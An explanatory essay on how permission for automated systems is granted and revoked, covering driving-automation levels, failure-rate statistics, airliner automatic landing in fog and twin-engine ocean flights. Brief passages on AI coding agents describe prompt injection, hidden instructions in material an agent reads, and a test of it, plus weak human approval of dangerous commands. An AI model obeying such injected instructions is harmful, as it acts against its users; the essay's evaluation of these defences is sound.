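# How trust in automated systems has been extended and withdrawn, from autopilots to AI agents

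## What it means to trust a machine with a task, and what counts as evidence

Automation is technology that selects information, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a person. Autopilots hold an airliner's course, some metro trains drive themselves between stations, and programs trade shares. AI agents, which are AI models with tools for running code, sending messages or changing files, write software. In each case, people decide how much the machine may do unwatched and can later withdraw that permission.

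The evidence behind these decisions is very uneven. Washington's metro lost automatic driving after a fatal crash in 2009 and began to get it back only in December 2024, according to *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation* (2025), an announcement by the city's transit agency, WMATA. Yet the function that drives the trains had not failed. *Safety Recommendation* (2010), by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, traced the crash to a track circuit that failed to detect a stopped train, so the control system kept commanding the train behind it to proceed. Users of coding agents, by contrast, extend trust with no formal test at all. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, including a setting called full auto-approve that lets the agent act without asking for confirmation of each action. Newer users turned it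 on in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%.

### Trust, autonomy and authority

In everyday speech, a regulator who certifies an autopilot and a pilot who feels at ease with it both "trust" it, but researchers use the word more narrowly. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. It treats reliance as a behaviour, which does not always match that attitude. An operator may trust a system but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

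Autonomy is how much a system is permitted to do without a person approving, supervising or being ready to take over. Regulators, makers, operators and users all grant this permission, and any of them may revoke it, either by withdrawing it or by narrowing it. Permission is separate from trust, since a company can order its staff to use a program they distrust, and a driver can completely trust a system that no regulator has cleared.

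Authority, as distinct from autonomy, is the range and force of the actions a system may take. An automatic emergency brake acts without asking anyone, but all it can do is brake for a moment. A coding agent that has to ask before every command has little autonomy, but it has a lot of authority if its account can delete a company's production database. Both matter when someone weighs evidence, because more autonomy removes the person who might have caught an error and more authority increases the damage the error can do.

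### Levels of automation

Engineers often describe autonomy in levels. SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, publishes the best-known scale for cars in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale classifies driving features by which part of the driving they leave to the person.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
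|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and takes over at once when necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions, and gets itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong | Rides as a passenger |
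| 5 | Does the same wherever a typical skilled driver could drive | Rides as a passenger |

Permission for a system to act should specify both its level of automation and its operating conditions, which are the places, weather, tasks and other circumstances in which it may act. SAE International treats these conditions separately from the level and gives the example of driverless airport shuttles, which have run at Level 4 for decades on enclosed courses that nothing else can enter. A Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather has a much harder task, despite its lower level.

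A level clearly states the roles intended for the machine and the person. The manufacturer assigns it according to what it designed the feature to do, not by measuring performance, and SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify the assignment. Under the scale, a driver who has fallen asleep behind a Level 3 system still counts as the person ready to take over. The levels do not rank merit, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. Showing that the machine and the person can fill their roles requires separate evidence.

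### Relying too much and too little

People can rely on automation too much or too little. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called the first error "misuse", which can lead people to monitor automation poorly or make biased decisions. They called the second "disuse", in which people reject automation that could have helped them. "Overuse" and "underuse" are plainer names, since "misuse" suggests bad intent and there is usually none.

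Lee and See give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

Lee and See propose calibrated trust as the remedy, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's abilities is overtrust and tends to produce overuse, while trust that falls short of them is distrust and tends to produce underuse. They add two refinements, resolution and specificity. A person whose confidence barely changes when a system becomes far better or far worse has poor resolution, even if that confidence is right on average. Specificity means that well-placed trust applies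 to a particular function at a particular moment, so a driver might rely on a car's speed control on a dry motorway but not on its steering in snow.

Calibrated trust differs from wariness. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. They tentatively suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation. Users may therefore benefit more from accurate information about where a system fails than from being told to be suspicious.

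### Kinds of evidence

That information can come from several places, and each has a characteristic blind spot.

In design analysis, engineers work out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow, before anything runs. This can identify failures too rare to turn up in any trial. It is also the natural way to look for common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts or copies. For example, if two sensors share a power supply, losing that supply disables both. But the analysis covers only the failures somebody thought of.

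Testers put a system in chosen situations and record what it does. Testing works best when there are few situations to cover. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock give the example of curtain air bags. Engineers can measure inflation time across a range of temperatures, crash some cars in a laboratory, and cover most of the conditions that matter. They cannot recreate everything that happens on public roads this way, so developers of driverless cars also drive them in traffic.

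In shadow operation, the system runs on real inputs while a person or an older system keeps control, and engineers compare its choices with what was actually done. Developers of driverless cars do something similar when a safety driver takes the wheel. They work out afterwards what the car would have done and whether it would have crashed. The method carries little risk, but the system's decisions are never carried out, so engineers don't see how it would handle a situation that its own early mistake had led to and that a good driver would never have reached.

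A service record is the count of a system's failures and of its hours, miles, landings or tasks in real use. It is attractive because it requires no theory of how the system might fail, but it grows slowly. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and were in 11 crashes, two with injuries and none with deaths. Researchers who compared this record with human driving found signs of fewer minor crashes. As Kalra and Paddock recount, the cars had driven too few miles to support any conclusion about injuries and deaths.

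A machine should be judged against people as they behave on the job, because a machine that fails sometimes may still fail less often than the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study the company commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with its coding agent and experimenters swapped an ordinary permission prompt for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time once they had seen 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. This is a clean measurement of overuse, though it comes from the company that sells the product. The testers were also working in a practice environment where they had little of their own to lose, so people guarding their own files may do better. Still, having a person approve every action is a much weaker safeguard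 than it sounds.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a system has run n times without a failure. How low can its failure rate be said to be?

If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run that long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

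Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. The bound means that any higher rate would produce a run with no failures less than one time in twenty, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n.

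The rule also gives the length of the failure-free run needed to support a claimed failure rate, which is 3 divided by that rate. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as their target, which requires about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components, which would reduce the requirement to about 64 million miles. One death during the test would raise the requirement at 95% confidence to about 435 million miles.

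Driving 275 million miles without a death would be enough to answer only the easiest question, whether the death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed to answer two harder questions.

| Question, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rate at or below the human rate, given no failures? | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
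| What is the rate, to within 20%? | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Is the rate 20% better than the human rate? | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes 80% power, so a fleet that really is 20% safer would have an 80% chance of passing. With 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion, it would fail half the time. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, showing it would take 215 billion miles. In general, statistical proof takes longer the safer a system is and the closer its safety is to that of whatever it replaces. The required mileage also depends partly on the regulator's standard. A regulator who only needs to know that the cars are at most slightly worse than human drivers could accept fewer miles.

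Crashes are common enough to count in a reasonable time, but they can replace deaths as a measure of safety only if machines have the same ratio of minor crashes to fatal ones as people do. There is no particular reason to expect that.

The human death rate is also less reliable than it looks. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved, so a driverless car that is safer than last decade's drivers may not be safer than today's. By one estimate, the official figures miss 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. They also include motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. Excluding motorcyclists lowers the human rate and raises the number of miles a driverless car must drive to show that it is as safe.

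A larger fleet of 2,000 cars on the same schedule would cover 275 million miles in under eight months. But a company with 2,000 cars on public roads already has most of the permission those miles were supposed to justify. Kalra and Paddock concluded that some uncertainty would remain when the public began to use the cars, and recommended pilot studies together with rules that regulators revise as results come in. An arrangement like this is a trust ladder, a series of steps that each grant more autonomy once the developer has produced specified evidence. The evidence or approval required to reach a step is called its gate.

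All of these figures rest on three assumptions, and real systems strain every one of them.

The trials have to be independent. Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. The testing firm tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models with the automated check switched on. If those were 720 independent trials, they would put the success rate of such attacks below about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are nearly the same trial repeated, and counting each scenario as one trial raises the bound to about 4%. Fleets of cars have the same problem, because cars running the same software share its faults.

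Miles driven count as evidence about a system only if the system stays the same. Strictly, a software update resets the count to zero. In practice, engineers argue that a small change leaves most of the old record valid. They are often right, but they have to show it by analyzing the design, since the miles alone can't establish it.

The conditions also have to stay the same. In a discussion of the RAND figures on an engineers' mailing list, one member calculated that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each could show in a year a crash rate as good as that of human drivers. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that this held only if the cars met the same range of conditions as human drivers, and met them as often. A million miles on dry suburban streets support a claim only about driving on such streets. With AI agents, attackers can also change the conditions deliberately.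 The attacks in the prompt-injection test were tuned against an older Claude model, so the clean result doesn't cover new attacks tuned against the current one.

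## Airliner autopilots and automatic landing in fog

Early autopilots only kept the aircraft level and on its heading. Gyroscopes sensed any tilt or drift, the autopilot moved the controls to correct it, and a pilot thousands of feet up had time to notice a mistake. A landing leaves little time for that, and fog hides the runway, so the pilot may be unable to see an error when it matters most. Regulators still came to allow automatic landings in fog, extending permission in steps defined by distances in feet.

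### From holding a course to touching down

By the 1950s an autopilot could also follow the instrument landing system (ILS), a pair of radio beams that mark the path down to a runway. The pilot took over at about 150 feet, according to a document from the period kept by Learning on Screen, a British moving-image archive. From there the pilot had to land by sight, mainly because the radio guidance wasn't accurate enough.

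The Blind Landing Experimental Unit did most of the work on the last 150 feet. The British government set it up at the end of the Second World War, after bombers had come home to find their airfields fogged in. *Blind Faith* (Ferrier, 2024) dates the unit's first equipment to November 1945, when its test aircraft had radio altimeters connected to their autopilots. A radio altimeter measures height from a signal reflected off the ground, and near the runway it is more precise than an altimeter that uses air pressure. *Blind Landing* (Charnley) describes the system the unit arrived at, in which the aircraft followed the ILS for most of the approach, then used the radio altimeter for height and a magnetic cable on the ground for sideways position. *Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques* (McManus) summarizes the finding that an ordinary autopilot could land an aircraft if engineers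 extended it and added a radio altimeter and an automatic throttle.

Airlines were slow to adopt automatic landing. In March 1963 The Spectator's *Fog Landings for Airliners* complained that operators were still reluctant, despite hundreds of thousands of experimental fog landings without, as far as the writer knew, a serious accident. The airlines had a better case than the magazine allowed, because by the 3/n rule even 300,000 landings without a fatal accident support only a claim that the rate is below about one in 100,000. The British regulator wanted a rate a hundred times lower.

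### One fatal accident in ten million landings

The Air Registration Board, which set airworthiness standards for British airliners, required the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing to be less than one in ten million. *Autoland Development for the VC10*, a history by Lumsden, a former scientist at the experimental unit, gives this figure but doesn't explain how the Board chose it. Showing from flights alone that a system met this requirement would take about 30 million landings without a fatal accident.

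Under current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (2026), an automatic landing must be at least as safe as an ordinary manual landing by sight. Manufacturers may not report a lower risk because fog is rare. If one landing in a hundred is automatic, for example, they may not divide the risk of an automatic landing by a hundred and present the average over all landings.

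A target of one in ten million was less demanding for 1960s electronics than it sounds, because the dangerous period is short. An airliner takes roughly 20 seconds to descend the last 200 feet and touch down. If we pessimistically assume that any autopilot failure in those 20 seconds is fatal, a single autopilot would need to average about 56,000 hours between failures to meet the target. With two autopilots, each able to finish the landing alone, an accident requires both to fail in the same 20 seconds, so each would need to average only about 18 hours between failures. This rough illustration assumes that both are working at the start and that the switch from one to the other never fails. Still, it shows why Elliott Brothers, which built the autopilot for the Vickers VC10 airliner, chose to duplicate it. Lumsden recounts that duplication brought the reliability required of each autopilot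 down to practical levels.

The calculation also depends on the two autopilots failing independently. If each fails once in 1,000 hours, and one failure in fifty has a cause that disables both, those failures alone reach the maximum rate the target allows. Elliott therefore gave each channel its own power supply and wiring, from the pilots' control panel to the units that moved the control surfaces.

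### The visibility categories

Regulators widened the operating conditions in steps defined by two measurements. Decision height is the height at which the pilot must abandon the landing and climb away unless they have seen enough to continue. Runway visual range is how far a pilot can see along the runway, as estimated by instruments beside it. The US figures below for Category I come from an FAA order, and the other US figures come from the FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018).

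| Category | Decision height | Lowest runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | 1,800 feet |
| II | 100 feet | 1,200 feet, or 1,000 with automatic landing or a head-up display approved to touchdown |
| III, fail-passive landing system | 50 feet | 600 feet |
| III, fail-operational landing and rollout systems | None needed | 300 feet |

Older documents divide Category III into IIIa, IIIb and IIIc, but the FAA dropped these labels in 2011. The agency now sets the minimum visibility for each landing from the aircraft's equipment, the crew's qualification and the quality of the runway's guidance signal, and the most restrictive of the three applies. A crew qualified to land in 300 feet of visibility, flying an aircraft approved for 600, therefore needs at least 600 feet.

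The last two rows of the table differ in what happens after a fault. When a fail-passive system fails, it leaves the aircraft in steady flight without any sharp movement, but the aircraft may no longer be able to land automatically, so the crew normally climbs away. A fail-operational system can lose any single component and still complete the landing. The Trident, a British three-engined airliner, did this with three autopilot channels. If one failed, a comparison could show which channel differed from the other two, and those two could complete the landing. The VC10 used two autopilots, each with its own monitor, and switched from one to the other when the monitor found a discrepancy.

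In Category I the pilot lands the aircraft. With a fail-passive system in Category III, the pilot looks up at 50 feet to check that the aircraft is about to touch down in the right place, and can reject the landing if it isn't. According to the FAA, a visual range of 600 feet is enough for that check but not for landing safely by sight without guidance. Below that visual range even the check becomes unreliable, so the thickest fog requires the second design, in which the equipment provides its own backup.

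Crews with fail-operational systems therefore generally use an alert height, set at 200 feet or lower, instead of a decision height. If a redundant part fails above the alert height, they abandon the approach, but if one fails below it, they can continue because the remaining equipment can complete the landing. Below that height, the FAA requires the system to suppress the warning that it has lost its redundancy, presumably because a crew seconds from touchdown could do nothing useful about it. The 300-foot visibility limit is roughly the least in which a pilot can steer off the runway and taxi, and has little to do with landing.

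Regulators have also relaxed the design requirements for systems used to land in low visibility. In *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions*, Brown and Gurney described the earlier consensus that any landing in visibility below 400 metres required a fail-operational automatic system. They noted that this requirement was nearly a decade old and that knowledge of fog, avionics and airline operations had advanced since. The FAA now accepts fail-passive systems in visibility as low as 600 feet, or about 175 metres.

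According to the FAST Museum, an aviation museum in Farnborough, the Trident made the first automatic landing on a scheduled passenger flight on 10 June 1965 and the first in blind conditions on 4 November 1966. Elliott planned a similar progression for the VC10. The autopilot would at first control only the aircraft's pitch in the final seconds, while the pilot kept it straight, and would take over steering once pitch control had worked in service. Mayes, of the instrument maker Smiths Industries, wrote in *Autolanding and Safety* in the late 1960s that the British requirements for blind landing were still technical notes and working drafts. Mayes thought this was because the Board was reluctant to invent arbitrary rules for something so new.

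### What simulation added to flight trials

Flying 30 million test landings was impractical. The first phase of VC10 trials produced just over 150 automatic touchdowns, and then the third aircraft tested, unlike the first two, floated too far along the runway before touching down. According to Lumsden, small differences between individual aircraft upset the computer that controlled the final levelling-off, and the engineers had to reprogram it to tolerate them. More good landings in the first two aircraft would not have revealed this problem.

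The programme then began using test flights to check predictions from simulations. In 1968 and 1969 the engineers measured how the real controls and autopilot responded, built those measurements into the simulations, and ran large numbers of simulated landings. The early predictions did not match the test flights closely enough, so the engineers had to improve their mathematical models of turbulence and of noise in the ILS beam.

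Manufacturers still work this way. The FAA limits the probability of each of several bad outcomes under normal conditions to one in a million: touching down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway, touching down more than 2,700 feet past it, or putting the outer wheels more than 70 feet from the centreline. On a runway 150 feet wide, wheels 70 feet from the centreline are five feet from the edge. For a bank steep enough to strike a wing on the ground, the limit is one in ten million. Manufacturers run fast simulations that vary the wind, weight, balance, approach speed and radio signal according to how often they expect each value to occur. Then they fly enough landings to show that the simulated aircraft and the real one behave alike. For wind, four landings at 80% or more of the intended limit can be enough, provided that the testers have tried to find wind at the full limit.

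Flight trials can test some requirements directly. At least 95% of approaches that continue below 500 feet should end in a successful landing, and the FAA asks for roughly 100 approaches to show it. That is about enough to support a claim of 95%, but a claim of one in a million also needs the simulation, which is only as reliable as its model of real conditions. Uneven ground before the runway, for example, can mislead a radio altimeter. The FAA asks makers to simulate a hilltop runway and a 20-foot sea wall, and calls for separate evaluations of particular aircraft at difficult airports.

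### How an airline earns permission

An airline needs its own approval to land in fog, separate from the approval of the aircraft. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima* (1999) covered both until the agency cancelled it on 20 May 2026. The 2026 guidance now covers aircraft approval, and the 2018 criteria cover airline approval.

An airline with only Category I experience that wants Category III approval starts with 100 landings, using the new system in weather no worse than Category I. Unlike in shadow operation, the system flies the aircraft, but a failure does little harm because the crew can see the runway in time to take over. The FAA requires 90% of the landings to succeed, and its inspectors should watch at least a tenth of them. The airline then typically spends six months limited to a visual range of at least 1,200 feet, or 1,000 with suitable equipment,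 and another six months limited to at least 600 or 700 feet. Only after that may it go down to 400 or 300 feet. Airlines with more experience need only 50 or 25 landings.

The landings and waiting periods test whether the airline's mechanics can maintain the equipment and whether its procedures work on ordinary flights. Because they allow ten failures in a hundred, they cannot test for a fatal accident rate of one in ten million. The manufacturer has already made the case that the system meets that standard. Crews need ground and flight training, competence checks, and recent practice. Mechanics need their own training, and the airline should evaluate each aircraft's system regularly, typically every 30 days for Category III, preferably by using it.

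For at least the first year after approval, the airline sends the FAA a monthly count of satisfactory and unsatisfactory approaches, with reasons for the unsatisfactory ones. It must also report as soon as possible any failure that made the crew intervene below 100 feet in weather worse than Category I. If problems recur, the airline is expected to act on its own, for instance by requiring better visibility or lighter winds. New flight-control equipment in an approved type requires another 25 or 50 landings, though part of the earlier service record still counts.

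### Permission withdrawn without a crash

British Airways removed automatic landing from the VC10 in 1973 and went back to Category I, although regulators had certified the aircraft for Category II in 1969. Its autopilots kept disconnecting when nothing was seriously wrong. The changeover between them was a particular weakness. Lumsden explains that the standby was often slightly out of step with the autopilot it replaced, so the aircraft jerked when the standby took over, and the standby disconnected too. A single fault could therefore disable two channels that had appeared independent. Engineers made many modifications, but each took too long to evaluate, and the disconnection rate never became acceptable for Category III. The airline also flew the VC10 largely to Africa and Asia, where fog was seldom a problem, while its Tridents served foggy European cities.

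Almost fifty years later, a new risk arose in the United States without any change to the aircraft. Mobile phone companies were about to start 5G services at 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz, close to the 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz band that radio altimeters use. Guidance reproduced by Thailand's aviation regulator, CAAT (2023), explains that an altimeter has to pick up faint reflections from the ground and may give a wrong height if it can't reject signals from a neighbouring band. In December 2021 the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2021) stated that altimeters could not be relied on in such interference. It covered every airliner and commuter aeroplane with a radio altimeter. According to the FAA's later summary, operators had to amend their flight manuals to prohibit certain operations that need radio altimeter data, wherever official notices identified interference.

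No crash prompted this. The FAA judged that decades of safe landings in a quieter radio environment no longer showed what would happen in the new one.

The FAA restored permission in stages. In January 2022 the phone companies delayed turning on some transmitters near airports, and the FAA began clearing particular altimeter models for particular runways as manufacturers supplied test data. Most of the US airline fleet had some clearance within weeks. Airlines then fitted filters or replacement altimeters. A second directive, in 2023, replaced the airport-by-airport notices with an equipment requirement. From July of that year, an aircraft needed an altimeter that could tolerate the interference to perform the restricted landings anywhere in the contiguous United States. Airlines had until February 2024 to bring their fleets up to that standard. Recovery was quicker than the VC10 engineers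 could manage, and I think much of the difference was due to the kind of fault.

 Engineers can test an altimeter's resistance to interference on a bench in days, whereas a rare disconnection shows up only over months of flying.

### More manual flying, same autopilot

In some accidents, crews relied too heavily on automation. In February 2009 a radio altimeter on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam, wrongly indicated that the aircraft was at ground level. The automatic throttle reduced the engines to idle, as it would for touchdown, while the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the approach path. The crew noticed the falling speed too late, and nine people died. In July 2013 the pilots of Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, approached San Francisco in clear weather. They believed that the automatic throttle would maintain their speed, but it was in a mode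 that did not. The aircraft hit a sea wall short of the runway, and three people died.

In January 2013, six months before the Asiana crash, the FAA issued a safety alert urging airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. It had found an increase in manual handling errors in data from normal flights, incidents and accidents. The FAA reasoned that autopilots had improved safety and reduced workload, but that using them continuously did not maintain the skills pilots need when an autopilot fails or does something unexpected.

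But encouragement is a weak way to get pilots to fly by hand more often. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots did so. However, since March 2019 airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to handle slow flight, stalls and unreliable speed readings manually. The FAA repeated its broader advice in 2017 and again in 2022, in guidance on managing the flight path that asks airlines to give pilots regular opportunities to practise in suitable conditions. Airlines still largely decide how much hand-flying to allow on passenger flights.

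## Twin-engine airliners over oceans: permission tied to a published failure rate

This case concerns engine reliability, not automation, but it is useful here because few schemes for extending trust in stages have such clear numerical conditions. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but if the other also stops over an ocean, the crew may have nowhere to land. Regulators therefore limit how far these aircraft may fly from an airport, and extend the limit for those whose engines rarely shut down in flight.

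The industry calls such flights ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine aeroplanes. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, a legal history (DeSantis, 2013), traces the limit to the piston engines of the early 1950s, which failed about once every 4,000 hours.

### From 60 minutes to 180 and beyond

US regulators adopted the 60-minute rule in 1953. It keeps a two-engine airliner within an hour of an adequate airport, measured at its speed on one engine in still air, unless the FAA authorizes a longer time. The rule had little effect on airlines until the late 1970s, when Airbus and Boeing began building two-engine airliners with the range to cross oceans. A Boeing 767 could fly from St Louis to Paris for about $30,000, compared with $56,000 for a 747. The 767 carried about half as many passengers, so it suited routes with too little demand to fill a 747.

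Lynn Helms, who headed the FAA, told Boeing it would be "a cold day in hell" before twins flew long routes over water. Helms worried more about the systems the engines power than about the engines themselves. If one engine failed, the other would have to keep the aircraft flying at lower, icier altitudes and also supply electricity, hydraulic pressure and heat for de-icing. Boeing offered an extra generator and longer-lasting fire suppression in the cargo hold, which reportedly persuaded Helms.

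The FAA had already allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, where airports were plentiful and the weather mild. It allowed 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988. In 2007 it turned the programme into a regulation and made longer diversions possible, limited mainly by systems such as fire suppression.

Under that regulation, an extended flight needs two approvals (FAA, 2007). The manufacturer obtains the first for a particular combination of aircraft and engine. It must show that the aircraft's systems can support the longest diversion, which requires, for example, at least three independent generators. The FAA then examines the service record, normally at least 250,000 engine-hours. (A twin accumulates two engine-hours for every hour it flies.) The main measure is the number of in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours across the world fleet, averaged over 12 months. The maximum is 0.05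 for 120 minutes, 0.02 for 180 minutes and 0.01 for anything longer. An aircraft that qualifies for 120 minutes with a rate above 0.02 also needs a list of corrections that should bring the rate down to 0.02.

The airline obtains the second approval. Under the 1988 guidance, it needed a year's experience with the aircraft and engine before flying 120 minutes from an airport, and another year at 120 minutes before moving to 180. The FAA could shorten these periods if the airline had equivalent experience.

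### The chance of losing both engines

Suppose each engine shuts down at a rate of r per hour, the flight lasts T hours, and a diversion takes d hours. The chance that one of the two engines shuts down during the flight is about 2rT. The chance that the other then shuts down during the diversion is about rd. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is

2rT × rd = 2r²Td

At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, r is 0.00002. On a ten-hour flight, the chance of a first shutdown is 0.0004, or one in 2,500. The chance that the other engine shuts down during a three-hour diversion is 0.00006, or about one in 17,000. Multiplying the two chances gives one double shutdown in about 42 million flights. The following figures apply the same calculation to the other limits and, for comparison, to the piston engines of 1952.

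| Longest diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines on a ten-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, piston engines | 0.25 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 42 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 91 million |

Each step permits a longer diversion, yet the calculated risk falls because the formula squares the shutdown rate but not the diversion time. The figures are pessimistic in one respect, since they assume that the first engine always stops at the farthest point from an airport.

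The published requirements looked more rigorous than the reasoning behind them. In 1987 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed the programme for the FAA and, as DeSantis recounts, found that regulators had not clearly stated how they were assessing the risk. The researchers also objected to measuring distance in still-air minutes, because a headwind could lengthen a diversion by 20% or more. That would raise the chance of a second engine failure by only about 20%, but a fire suppression system designed for 120 minutes could run out before landing. When the pilots' union asked for the review, the FAA initially resisted and released it only a year later.

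### When one fault stops both engines

The calculation greatly underestimates the risk if the two shutdowns can have the same cause. Suppose one shutdown in a hundred has a cause that also stops the other engine before the aircraft can land. The chance of losing both is then one in 2,500 multiplied by one in 100, or one in 250,000 flights. That is about 170 times the estimate for independent failures.

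Shared causes would produce fewer double failures than coincidence only if they accounted for fewer than about one shutdown in 17,000. Engineers could hardly establish this from a service record. By the 3/n rule, they would need to see about 50,000 shutdowns without a shared cause, which would take 2.5 billion engine-hours at the 180-minute rate. More reliable engines also help less than the formula suggests, because halving the shutdown rate cuts coincidental double failures by three quarters but those with a shared cause by only half.

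Fuel problems are an obvious way for both engines to fail together. In July 1983 an Air Canada 767 left Montreal with about half the fuel it needed because the ground crew had converted units incorrectly. Both engines stopped, and the captain, an experienced glider pilot, landed on a former air force base. In January 2008 ice in the fuel system restricted the flow to both engines of a British Airways 777 approaching Heathrow, and it crashed just short of the runway without killing anyone. The FAA does not record a shutdown when an engine loses thrust but keeps running, so a failure like the one at Heathrow could bring down an aircraft without raising the published shutdown rate.

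Mechanics can also disable both engines by making the same mistake twice. In the first months of extended flights, maintenance errors caused oil shortages that led crews to shut down engines three times. In one case, mechanics had not tightened a part on a gearbox. The FAA therefore requires airlines to have dual-maintenance procedures, which reduce the chance that one person will repeat an error on both engines, for example by assigning a different mechanic to each. Airlines must also check the aircraft before each extended flight, track oil consumption and engine condition, and verify that repairs to important systems have worked. The 2007 regulation added a low-fuel warning that alerts the crew while they can still complete a diversion.

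### What happens when an airline exceeds the rate

Airlines feared losing their permission through bad luck, and the FAA acknowledged the problem with an example. If 100 twins each fly ten hours a day, they accumulate 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns while staying below the limit of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. Ten twins accumulate only 73,000, so a single shutdown raises the airline's rate for the year to 0.014. Even if its engines were twice as reliable as the limit requires, such an airline would have at least one shutdown in about three years out of ten.

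A high shutdown rate therefore triggers an investigation, but the FAA does not revoke an airline's approval for that reason alone. The airline must investigate every shutdown and report its corrections. If more shutdowns follow and the FAA finds a common cause or a systemic problem in the airline's programme, it may shorten the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval until the airline has fixed the problem.

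Engines became more reliable under this arrangement. Before 1985 the FAA considered a shutdown rate of 0.02 the best the industry could achieve, but by 2007 rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower. The FAA credits better designs and aggressive maintenance prompted by the programme. Airlines also had a financial reason to cooperate. Those at a seminar around 1991 estimated that a shutdown cost an average of $850,000.

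### The Boeing 777: approval without a service record

Under the 250,000-hour requirement, airlines would have had to fly Boeing's 777, a large twin designed for long routes, near airports for years before using its full range. Its competitors, the four-engine Airbus A340 and the three-engine McDonnell Douglas MD-11, could cross the Pacific immediately. Boeing asked the FAA for 180-minute approval from the 777's first day in service.

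The FAA agreed in principle and published special conditions in 1994. Boeing had to design the engines and their supporting systems to avoid shutdowns, and show that it had eliminated the causes of shutdowns seen on other aircraft. It also had to run an engine through 3,000 simulated flights and an aircraft through 1,000, meet a reliability standard during testing, and correct relevant problems before approval. Boeing argued that 97% of propulsion problems appeared within the first 3,000 cycles. Its test crews also flew eight three-hour diversions on one engine.

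Opponents doubted that tests could replace ordinary use. Gary Wagner, an Air Canada pilot, asked why anyone would take a new aircraft to the edge of its limits before working out the bugs. Airbus, which had a commercial interest in the debate because it sold the four-engine A340, warned that a few dramatic incidents could turn the public against all extended twin-engine flights. The FAA had seen two earlier proposals for early approval fail when the engines fell short of expectations.

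The sceptics were right that the tests could prove little statistically. The 777 test programme had flown more than 3,000 hours by 1995, or about 6,000 engine-hours. Even with no shutdowns, that would show only that the shutdown rate was below about 0.5 per 1,000 engine-hours, 25 times the limit for 180-minute approval. The case for approval therefore depended on the design work and on the assumption that engineers already knew how jet engines usually fail.

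European regulators were more cautious. They would allow 120 minutes at launch if the aircraft met strict requirements, but 180 minutes only after 20,000 hours for the Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce engines, or 50,000 for General Electric's, which was a new design. If these were engine-hours, completing them without a shutdown would show only that the shutdown rates were below about 0.15 and 0.06 per 1,000 hours. The European approach could catch frequent early faults, but it could not prove the 0.02 rate either.

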